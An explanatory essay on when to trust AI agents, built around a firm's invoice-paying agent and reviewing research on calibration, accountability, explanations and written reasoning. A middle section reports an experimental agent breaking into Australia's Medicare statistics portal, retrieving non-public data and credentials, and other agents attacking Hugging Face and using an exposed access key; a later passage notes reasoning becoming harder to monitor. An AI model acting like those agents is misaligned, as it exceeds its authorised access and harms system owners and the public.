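When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Laplace's formula puts the chance of success on the next trial at 83% after four successes and 17% after four failures. These percentages are not quite comparable to the persuasion rates, since people can agree with an adviser on one question without trusting it in general, but participants evidently learned from the record.

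Without feedback, participants learned nothing useful. The unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Participants had dealt with an adviser that was wrong every time, but they had no track record to judge it by because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. A director who never checks payments is in much the same position, however long she has used the agent.

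Good advice did not build trust gradually, either. Reliance on the models tended to be high from the start and fell only when there was evidence of errors. In an experiment that compared advisers and gave feedback, language models persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a helpful record benefited the models more than the humans. These results are hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms. But the first experiment used students, and four conversations are a very short record.

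Studies that track trust over a session have found different trends. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people writing with a language model. Their trust in it rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn on a 7-point scale, while their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), trust fell over 15 cases, but the trend was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for experimental condition. Writing seldom has a clear right or wrong answer, which may be one reason trust could rise largely unchecked in the first study.

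Longer studies are rarer. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and tentatively suggests that they may have come to rely too much on AI for complex technical tasks. It is hard to tell from a survey like this whether people relied on AI more because they trusted it too much or because the tools improved.

### From one task to another

A firm that is happy with its invoice agent will eventually want to give it other work. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise in such cases. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 tasks.

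People did not change their estimate for most random pairs of questions. They did when the questions seemed related, and a wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than a right one. Some of their inferences would have been sensible about a person but not about the models of the time. For example, one model worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

A stronger model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who concludes that the second model is good at mathematics will give it single-variable problems and get wrong answers. She would never have given those problems to the first model.

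They then compared eight language models with people's expectations at different deployment thresholds. Their threshold is *L*/(*L* + *G*), the same as for the invoice agent. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 99%, it came last with 0.379, because people had become too confident in it for work where errors do so much harm. But the top score at 99% was only 0.392, so the reversal was slight. This result also depended on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on a small language model's predictions of what people would believe.

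Developers have long since replaced these models, so the ranking is out of date, but people may still generalise from one answer to another. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices in a series of decisions were, on average, closer to human choices than to the model's actual choices. Someone who assumes that an AI system resembles a person will expect a system that can reconcile a foreign-currency ledger to be able to add up a column of figures, as a person could. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which users overgeneralised about what a language model can or can't do.

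In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much trust in an AI system carries over from one task to the next. Their 240 participants used one simulated system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. Each additional 10 points in a participant's estimate of the system's accuracy at the end of one task was associated with an additional 3 to 4 points in their estimate at the start of the next.

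Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, because the same system does all three tasks, and skill at one may be some evidence of skill at another. How much trust should carry over depends on how strongly the system's accuracies on the tasks are correlated, which users mostly don't know.

Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule implies. Someone who starts at 50% and sees two successes should move to 75% by Laplace's formula, but at half that rate would reach only about 62.5%. Slow learning keeps users from overreacting to an agent's single error, but it also means they take longer to notice that a new task is going badly.

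People seem to generalize more from evidence of performance than from advertising. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Displaying three functions made it seem more versatile but did not reliably raise people's ratings of its ability, benevolence or integrity.

Users also don't necessarily act on what they learn about where a tool fails. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared errors on easy tasks with errors on hard ones. Whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks affected how well people expected the tool to perform, but had no significant effect on how much they relied on it.

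If the director also wants the agent to answer suppliers' complaints, its 300 clean payments are a reason to let it try, but she should count its successes and failures with complaints separately. To do that, she would need some way of finding out when an answer was wrong. Before the agent has answered any complaints, Laplace's formula puts its chance of success at 1/2. She could reasonably start somewhat higher if she thinks the two jobs need the same skills.

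## What does holding an agent to account add?

Checking a sample of payments may reveal that the invoice agent sent $4,000 to the wrong account, but it won't bring the money back or give anyone a reason to take more care next time. If a clerk had made the mistake, the director could hold him to account, both to recover the money and to give him a reason to be more careful.

### Four parts of accountability

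Suppose the clerk made the $4,000 mistake. To hold him to account, the director first has to know that he made the payment. If four people share one login, she doesn't know whom to ask, and none of them has much reason to be careful.

He then has to give his reasons. If he says that two suppliers have almost the same name, she can guess where the error will recur and rename one of them in the ledger. Expecting to explain himself may also lead him to check a payment before he sends it.

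Consequences such as a warning or a lost bonus give him a stronger motive, but they don't recover the firm's money. Repair means ringing the bank, getting back what he can, and changing how he checks account numbers.

A contract can provide some of this for the invoice agent. If the developer agrees to repay 90% of the loss from any wrong payment, the firm's loss falls from $990 to $99, and the threshold falls from 99% to 99/109, or about 91%. An agent that is right 98% of the time now saves the firm almost $8 per bill on average.

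The contract also gives the developer a motive to prevent wrong payments. If a better check on account numbers would cost the developer $50,000 a year and prevent 100 wrong payments, customers would save $99,000. Without the contract, the developer would be paying for a benefit that goes to others, but under the contract the check also benefits the developer, because it avoids $89,100 in repayments.

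But the firm can only claim for errors it notices. If it notices one in five, the developer repays 18% of the losses on average, and the threshold is back up to almost 99%.

### Incentives in place of good will

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi would say that this contract provides assurance rather than trust. In his terms, trust is expecting good conduct because of a person's character and good will, while assurance is expecting it because the person would suffer too much for behaving badly. He imagines a man with a device in his throat that makes him swallow a thousand needles whenever he lies. Anyone who knows about the device can believe what the man says, even if he is a scoundrel.

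In a 1994 paper, Toshio and Midori Yamagishi used the distinction to explain why Americans expressed more trust in people in general than Japanese respondents did. They argued that stable, long-term relationships in Japan provide a lot of assurance, so people there have less need to judge whether a stranger means well.

Assurance lasts only as long as the incentives do. A developer close to bankruptcy, for example, has less to fear from a claim for damages. Good conduct under strong incentives is also weak evidence of good will, as with the binding contracts described earlier. In the invoice case, the incentives apply only to the developer. Rewards during training may have shaped the agent's behaviour, but a fine after the event takes nothing from the agent.

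### When having to explain oneself helps

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviewed experiments on people who expected to have to justify their judgments. Accountability made some of them think harder and more self-critically. Others told their audience what it wanted to hear, or defended what they had already done.

According to the review, accountability is most likely to improve thinking if people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what the audience believes. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people reached the judgment than how it turned out.

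People held to account tend to adopt their audience's view if they know it in advance. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments in their own defence. Judging them only by results can make them persist with a failing project, because only success would vindicate the original decision. Extra effort can also do harm, since people trying to be thorough may give weight to irrelevant details.

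So the director should tell the bookkeeper who reviews the agent's payments on Monday that she will ask on Friday how the bookkeeper checked them. If she asks only after a $4,000 loss, the bookkeeper will probably offer a defence. If she has already told everyone how much she likes the agent, the bookkeeper may tell her that it is working well.

These experiments tested people, so they don't show whether an AI agent would do better work if told in its instructions that it would have to explain itself.

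### Apology and denial

After a failure, the trustee also has to decide what to admit. In two experiments published in 2004, Peter Kim and three colleagues showed participants a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. Some participants heard that the candidate had not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. Others heard that the candidate had knowingly understated a client's income to please the client, a failure of integrity. The candidate either apologised or denied responsibility.

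Apology repaired trust better than denial when the alleged failure was one of competence, and denial worked better when it was one of integrity. The usual explanation is that people know competent colleagues sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does little damage and suggests that the person will improve. But people treat a single dishonest act as a sign of a dishonest character, so admitting one does a lot of damage.

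The researchers also varied whether evidence of guilt or innocence came out later. Candidates who turned out to be guilty did better if they had apologised, while those who turned out to be innocent did better if they had denied the accusation. A dishonest trustee who expects never to be found out therefore has a reason to deny guilt, and the trustor can't learn much from a denial alone. The participants had no history with the candidate and no money at stake, so their reactions may differ from those of a firm that has just lost $4,000.

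### Koskinen's argument from science

Scientists often depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that AI tools don't fit into this arrangement:

1. Collaborative science needs trust. Nobody in a large team can vouch for the whole result, so each member has to trust the others not to invent data or work carelessly. Peer review and good records reduce the risk, but reviewers and record-keepers have to be honest too.
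2. This kind of trust needs a trustee who can take responsibility. Koskinen accepts the distinction between trust and reliance that Baier drew. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts the people who built it, because they understand it and can answer for it.
3. Many AI tools have no such people behind them. Their calculations are so fast and complex that no human could know everything relevant about how they reach a result. Koskinen calls this essential opacity, a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. It affects developers as well as users, so nobody can take "full, informed responsibility" for the tool.

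Koskinen's example is a small printed patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. The researchers who designed it could not fully explain why it worked. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler error.

One response is to treat the scientist and the tool as a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. Koskinen objects that the scientist can't explain the tool's part of the work, or trust a developer to explain it. Another response is to accept that the tool has become a "quasi-agent" that scientists depend on as they would a colleague, even though it can't answer for anything. In Koskinen's view, that breaks the network of trust that science relies on.

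Human minds are opaque too, but Koskinen replies that science doesn't accept a researcher's private thinking as grounds for a claim. The researcher has to give a public justification that others can check. If an opaque classifier produces the claim, there may be no separate justification to give. Koskinen sees no problem where there is one, and agrees that scientists can safely use opaque tools to suggest hypotheses that they then test by other means.

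This exception covers most of the invoice agent's work. The bill, the order and the supplier's bank details justify a payment, whatever happened inside the model, and a bookkeeper can check all three. The exception would not cover an agent that blocked a supplier as likely fraudulent without being able to point to anything suspicious in the documents.

### Can the developer answer for the agent?

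A natural reply to Koskinen is that the people who build and use an AI system can answer for it. This reply works if people can be responsible for something they don't fully understand. Drug companies, for example, sell some medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, but they can still answer for their trials, report side effects and compensate patients.

An AI developer can likewise answer for what it tested, what access it gave the agent, and how soon it told people about a failure. It can be identified, punished and made to repair the damage. It is less able to give reasons, because it can say why it released the agent but perhaps not why the agent paid a particular bill twice.

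Koskinen could accept all this and say that it justifies relying on the agent, not trusting it. Koskinen makes much the same point about philosophers who think that thorough testing justifies the use of opaque simulations. Lacking what trust adds to reliance is a serious loss in science, where giving reasons is much of the job, but an accounts department may care more about getting its money back.

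The law has long dealt with people who act on behalf of others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the common law of agency and the economic theory of the principal-agent problem to AI agents. Delegating a task can cause trouble because the agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion over how to do the task, and may not be loyal.

Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. A human employee would take some of those limits for granted.

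Principals usually deal with these problems through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three might fail with AI agents because they make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. In the invoice case, a bonus wouldn't motivate the agent. A bookkeeper who can review 300 payments a month couldn't keep up if the agent made 300 a minute. A court can order a dishonest clerk to repay what he took, but the agent has no money or property to repay with.

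Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make agents' activities visible and to settle who is liable for them. Extending agency law isn't enough to settle liability, because that law defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it. There are also at least two parties who could be liable. If the agent loses $50,000, the developer may blame the firm for setting the spending limit too high, and the firm may blame the developer for the model.

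### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental agent that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the agent's tasks was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme.

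The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read internal files, retrieved public and non-public data, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
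| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

For the first 54 days, the main failure was that OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach. It found the breach only because it reviewed old training runs after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. For the next 29 days, it knew and didn't tell the government. It then emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and the email took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

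OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. In the email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports that on 24 September the deputy prime minister said the agent had used three of the other government sites only as a member of the public might. But in its statement a few days later, OpenAI said that its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system.

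OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. The missing credentials show why a company might wait, but OpenAI waited 29 days and still got that detail wrong. Kwon concluded that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

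KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that, according to Kwon, staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This explanation presents the delay as a failure of competence, and apologies worked best for that kind of failure in Kim's experiments. A listener who thought OpenAI had been protecting its reputation would see a failure of integrity, and might find the apology less convincing.

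OpenAI's repairs are easier to check than its motives. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. It is also reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

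None of this required anyone to explain what happened inside the model. OpenAI could describe the task, the agent's actions and its own delay, and the committee asked mostly about these. But Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, so the government could hold the company to account largely because the company had reported itself.

### Duties to report and to pay

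Suppose a company expects that reporting a breach will cost it $100,000 in clean-up and bad publicity, and that it has a 5% chance of being discovered if it keeps quiet. A $1 million fine for concealment adds only $50,000 to the expected cost of silence. If discovery brought no other costs, the fine would have to exceed $2 million for reporting to be cheaper. Governments can also reduce the cost of reporting. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of another outlet's article, says that Australia is expected to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties.

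Some duties already have dates:

| Rule | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must test them and report serious incidents | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
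| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products, including software, must compensate people they harm, without proof of fault | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Fortune (2026) lists the time limits for reports under Article 55 as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. Article 55 itself requires only that reports be made "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets limits in days. OpenAI's 29 days would have exceeded a 15-day limit, though Article 55 governs reports to European authorities about incidents that meet its definition of "serious".

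Fortune also reported in September 2026 that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. This is consistent with SB 53, whose definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires a developer to hire an outside auditor, although the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

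Australia plans to go further. On 10 November 2026 its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report incidents quickly. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. A court could judge those steps without anyone fully understanding the model, so the offence would hold developers to the weaker kind of responsibility, which they are able to take.

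For now, these are mostly intentions. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty to report and set no start date. According to HeadTopics, the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime. In the United States, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other alleged incidents, seeking money and an injunction, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian-language report.

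Little of this helps a firm with a misdirected payment. Under the EU directive, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. That would help with opacity, but only individuals can claim, for harms such as injury or damage to private property. The director has to rely mainly on her contract with the developer. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees of $6,000, the firm could recover all of a $4,000 loss but only $6,000 of a $400,000 one.

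## Does an agent have to be understood to be trusted?

If the contract leaves the firm to bear most of a $400,000 loss, the director may want to know how the agent decides what to pay before she lets it handle that much money. The 1995 definition of trust doesn't require her to know this. She can be willing to be vulnerable to an agent she doesn't understand, as most patients are to their surgeons. It is harder to say whether she can have good grounds for that willingness without knowing how the agent works.

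### Human minds are opaque too

The director has never directly observed her clerk's thinking either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics who overestimate how transparent people can be may, possibly for that reason, hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. They review evidence that human decisions have many transparency problems too.

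Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the concern is mistaken.

The second premise looks weak even if the first is true. A hospital that found its surgeons as hard to question as its software might decide that both should improve. Opacity might also do less harm in people than in software. Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, and describe two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

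Good evidence suggests that people overestimate how well they understand each other. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) starts with the case of Eric Loomis, an American whose six-year sentence rested partly on an algorithm's assessment that he was likely to reoffend. He appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and he couldn't find out how it had produced that assessment. But judges also assess defendants every day without explaining how.

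In three experiments, each with about 400 online workers, participants considered how a person or an algorithm makes a particular decision. Some rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, while others first had to explain the process in detail.

| Decision | Who decides | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant reoffend? | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
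| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Is a job applicant suitable? | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Does a scan show disease? | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process lowered the ratings for people about twice as much as those for algorithms, or more. Much of the apparent advantage of human decision-makers was therefore illusory, though the recruiter still led by 0.8 points.

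Bonezzi and his colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does much the same. In a further experiment, some participants read that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and others read that they are bad at it. When participants then tried to explain how the judge decides, their ratings of their own understanding fell by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. The same information did not significantly change the illusion of understanding the algorithm. In another experiment, people who thought about how they differed from a radiologist had a smaller illusion of understanding one.

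These experiments tested whether people can explain a decision, not whether they can predict it. The director may know which bills her clerk would bring to her even if she can't say how he spots a suspicious one.

### What people know about one another

People can often predict each other without inspecting each other's minds because they have similar motives, upbringings and weaknesses. If a six-person office receives a $90,000 bill for printer paper, the director expects her clerk to stop and ask, because she would. She can also guess his likely mistakes. He may swap two digits in an account number when tired, but he is unlikely to invent a supplier. She can often predict him fairly well by imagining herself in his place, even though this tells her little about how his mind works.

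This is a good reply to Hill's second premise. The clerk and the invoice agent may be equally opaque, but the director has a source of knowledge about the clerk that she mostly lacks for the agent. The studies of how users generalise from one answer to another show that people can make serious mistakes when they predict a language model's behaviour as though it were a person. They are tempted to do so because language models learn from human writing and resemble people in many ways.

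The reply has limits, because similarity is a matter of degree. A director may misjudge a clerk from a very different background, and con artists exploit people who assume others are like themselves. The reply gives her a reason to be more careful with AI in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that she must see inside an agent before she can trust it.

### Running the black box

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that an agent doesn't have to be understood to be trusted. He considers the ability to run a model at will both necessary and sufficient for trust. Interpretability, the ability to understand the model's inner workings, is in his view neither. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker, and gradually learn to trust the device.

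Shen distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

- **Level 0:** The person doesn't know that the model exists.
- **Level 1:** She knows about it but can run it only in limited ways.
- **Level 2:** She can run it at will on any input, but can't see inside.
- **Level 3:** She can also see inside and understand how it reaches its decisions.

He borrows the idea of trust in a contract from Jacovi and colleagues. Judging whether a model will keep a contract requires evidence of how it behaves on the tasks the contract covers. Level 2 is sufficient because it lets someone collect that evidence. Level 3 adds only a view inside the model, which is therefore unnecessary.

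Seeing inside a model isn't sufficient for trust either, except for simple models and simple contracts. Programmers test a complicated program even after reading every line of it, and doctors want trials of a new drug even when the theory behind it is convincing. Shen therefore concludes that for most real problems someone has to run the model.

The argument is valid given his definitions, but "sufficient" means sufficient in principle. If bills can differ in 20 yes-or-no ways, such as whether they are foreign, handwritten or overdue, there are over a million kinds of bill, and nobody will test them all. Shen concedes that testing can take enormous effort.

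Few customers have level 2 access. Shen puts someone who uses a closed model through a web app with usage limits at level 1. He also treats a model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. But an agent that reads live email rarely gets the same input twice, it may behave differently if it recognises a test, and its developer may change it next month.

### Situations the record doesn't cover

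A good record on familiar cases may not carry over to new ones. Shen mentions early medical models that did well on data from one hospital, so people wrongly concluded that they would do well at another.

Such failures often come from shortcuts. One image classifier identified chocolate sauce by the spoons that often appeared beside it in the training pictures. Its record on similar pictures would look fine. But anyone who knew it relied on spoons could predict, without testing it on new pictures, that it would do poorly when the sauce appeared without one.

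The invoice agent might similarly recognise a supplier by the logo on the bill and pay whatever account the bill gives. As long as every bill with a genuine logo has the right bank details, the agent's record will be perfect. If one bill in 2,000 is a forgery with a copied logo, a random sample of 300 has only about a 14% chance of including one. An engineer who found out that the agent relied on logos could test it with a forged bill the same day.

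A careful tester would probably think to test forged logos anyway. Inspection is more useful for shortcuts that nobody would think to test, like the spoons.

Looking inside an agent is also better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the engineer learns that the agent goes by logos, she knows it is unsafe with forgeries. But if she learns that it compares bank details, she still has to run it to find out whether it compares them correctly every time. Shen accepts that looking inside can find faults and save a great deal of data. So for novel situations, his claim that interpretability isn't necessary holds only if somebody already knows which situations to test.

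### What explanations do to users

Most users see only an explanation of a model's output, such as a list of the factors that mattered most or a paragraph of reasons. The explanation may not match what happened inside the model, so users have to decide whether to trust it as well as the model.

Early results were discouraging. Shen cites a 2021 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were less able to correct a model's mistakes when the model was interpretable, so a model that looks understandable may make its users less watchful.

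Explanations tend to go with slightly higher trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found a correlation of about 0.2, so explainability would account for only about 4% of the differences in trust. The correlation also doesn't show whether the trust was warranted.

We can test whether explanations improve calibration by checking whether people make better decisions with them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled comparisons involving 7,706 participants who received AI advice with or without an explanation. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which means the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people without them. In the most carefully conducted studies, the effect was 0.05 and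 could have been due to chance. The effect did not differ significantly between explanations that listed influential factors, gave similar examples or showed what would have changed the answer.

Those studies were about classification tasks, and few tested the fluent explanations that language models write. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from a language model. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The five groups had 25 people each.

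| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw written reasoning accepted more right answers than those who saw no explanation, and about as many wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that written reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right. That conclusion better describes the effect of the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

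Arguments for and against the answer gave the best results on wrong answers and are sensible to try. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgments and could easily be luck.

Participants in the study did judge the AI's answers less accurately when they felt helped by its written reasoning. When they said the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct.

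For the invoice agent, even the best of these explanations would add little. Suppose a bookkeeper reads the agent's arguments for and against each payment and tells right payments from wrong ones as well as the participants told right answers from wrong ones. She would then be 1.44 times (67.7/46.9) as likely to approve a right payment as a wrong one. If the agent is right 98% of the time, 98.6% of the payments she approves will be right, which is still below the 99% threshold. To reach it, she would have to be about twice as likely to approve a right payment as a wrong one.

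### Missing steps and open documents

Some faults in an explanation are much harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a picture, a short scenario, and an AI model's moral judgment with an explanation. The researchers left some explanations intact and put one kind of error into each of the others. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those that contained an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the intact explanations, so the 39% includes some guesses.

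An invoice agent could easily leave a step out of its explanation. It might correctly write that the amount matches the order and the supplier is on the approved list, but not mention that the supplier's bank details changed on Tuesday.

People who agreed more with the model's verdict trusted the model more (a correlation of 0.82), and those who trusted it more were less likely to report an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people who agree with a verdict don't examine the reasoning. But this could equally mean that people who noticed an error sensibly trusted the model less. It is harder to explain away their finding that confident wording made people less likely to report errors, although the wording didn't change how much they said they trusted the model.

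Unlike the participants in both experiments, the bookkeeper can open the documents. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on disputed claims, along with the two documents behind each verdict. Participants could click to open the documents before either using the verdict or asking for more research. They overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation.

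Participants who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents. The study can't show whether the trust or the reliance came first. Warren and colleagues mention earlier work in which people followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time, so having the documents one click away on the same screen probably matters.

An invoice agent might therefore improve the bookkeeper's accuracy more by showing the bill, the order and the supplier's bank details side by side than by writing a persuasive paragraph. If the agent does write an explanation, it should probably say where it could be wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which explanations that showed where and why an AI might fail improved people's reliance on it more than generic explanations did.

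### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives only a partial view of the process, because the model produces the text through calculations that stay hidden.

How much a model's written reasoning reveals depends on whether the model needs it to reach the answer. *The AI Black Box* (2025), a page from a laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, distinguishes hard problems from easy ones. On a hard problem, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down intermediate steps, much as most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers without paper. Those steps help cause the answer. On an easy problem, the model may write an explanation only because it was trained to, and the answer might have been the same without it.

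If the invoice agent adds up 40 line items in writing, the written total probably determines what it pays. But if it writes "the supplier is on the approved list", it may or may not have used the list. An engineer can test this by removing the supplier from the list and running the invoice again. If the agent still writes that sentence and pays, it wasn't paying because the supplier was on the list.

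Users often don't see the original reasoning either. According to Palod and colleagues, the leading developers appear to show a summary of it, which may leave out the one line that matters.

Partial evidence can still be valuable. Suppose 2% of an agent's payments are wrong, and a reviewer reads the reasoning behind every payment and stops those where it reveals a fault. If the reasoning reveals the fault in 60% of the wrong payments, only about 0.8% of the remaining payments are wrong, which is few enough to meet the threshold for trusting the agent. If it reveals the fault in only 20% of them, about 1.6% are still wrong, which is too many. A payment whose reasoning shows no fault is safer than an unchecked one, but how much safer depends on how often the reasoning behind wrong payments reveals the fault.

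That rate can change. MGH warns on its page that future models may do more of their reasoning in internal calculations instead of words, and that training could produce explanations that sound logical but don't reflect how the model decided. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Anyone who depends on written reasoning as a safeguard would have to keep measuring how much it reveals about the model's decisions.

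### What behavioural evidence can replace

When an agent pays the wrong account, its behaviour can help the director work out whether the cause was a smudged digit or a general problem with foreign banks. If she can run the agent on test bills, she can give it the same bill with a clean scan. If it now finds the right account, the smudge probably caused the error. If it doesn't, she can try bills from other foreign suppliers. This test would be less reliable with a clerk, because he would remember his mistake.

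Comparing many decisions can also reveal patterns that no single explanation would. MGH's page describes a medical AI that gives a sensible reason for each patient's treatment but, across all patients, treats people differently according to their insurance or zip code. An invoice agent might pay small suppliers a week later than large ones and have a plausible reason every time, so the director would have to compare payment dates to discover the pattern.

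Observing an agent's behaviour is a poorer substitute for understanding it when the dangerous cases are rare and nobody has thought to test them. If the director can't see how the agent works, the director has to rely on spending limits or have the agent pass unfamiliar bills to a person.

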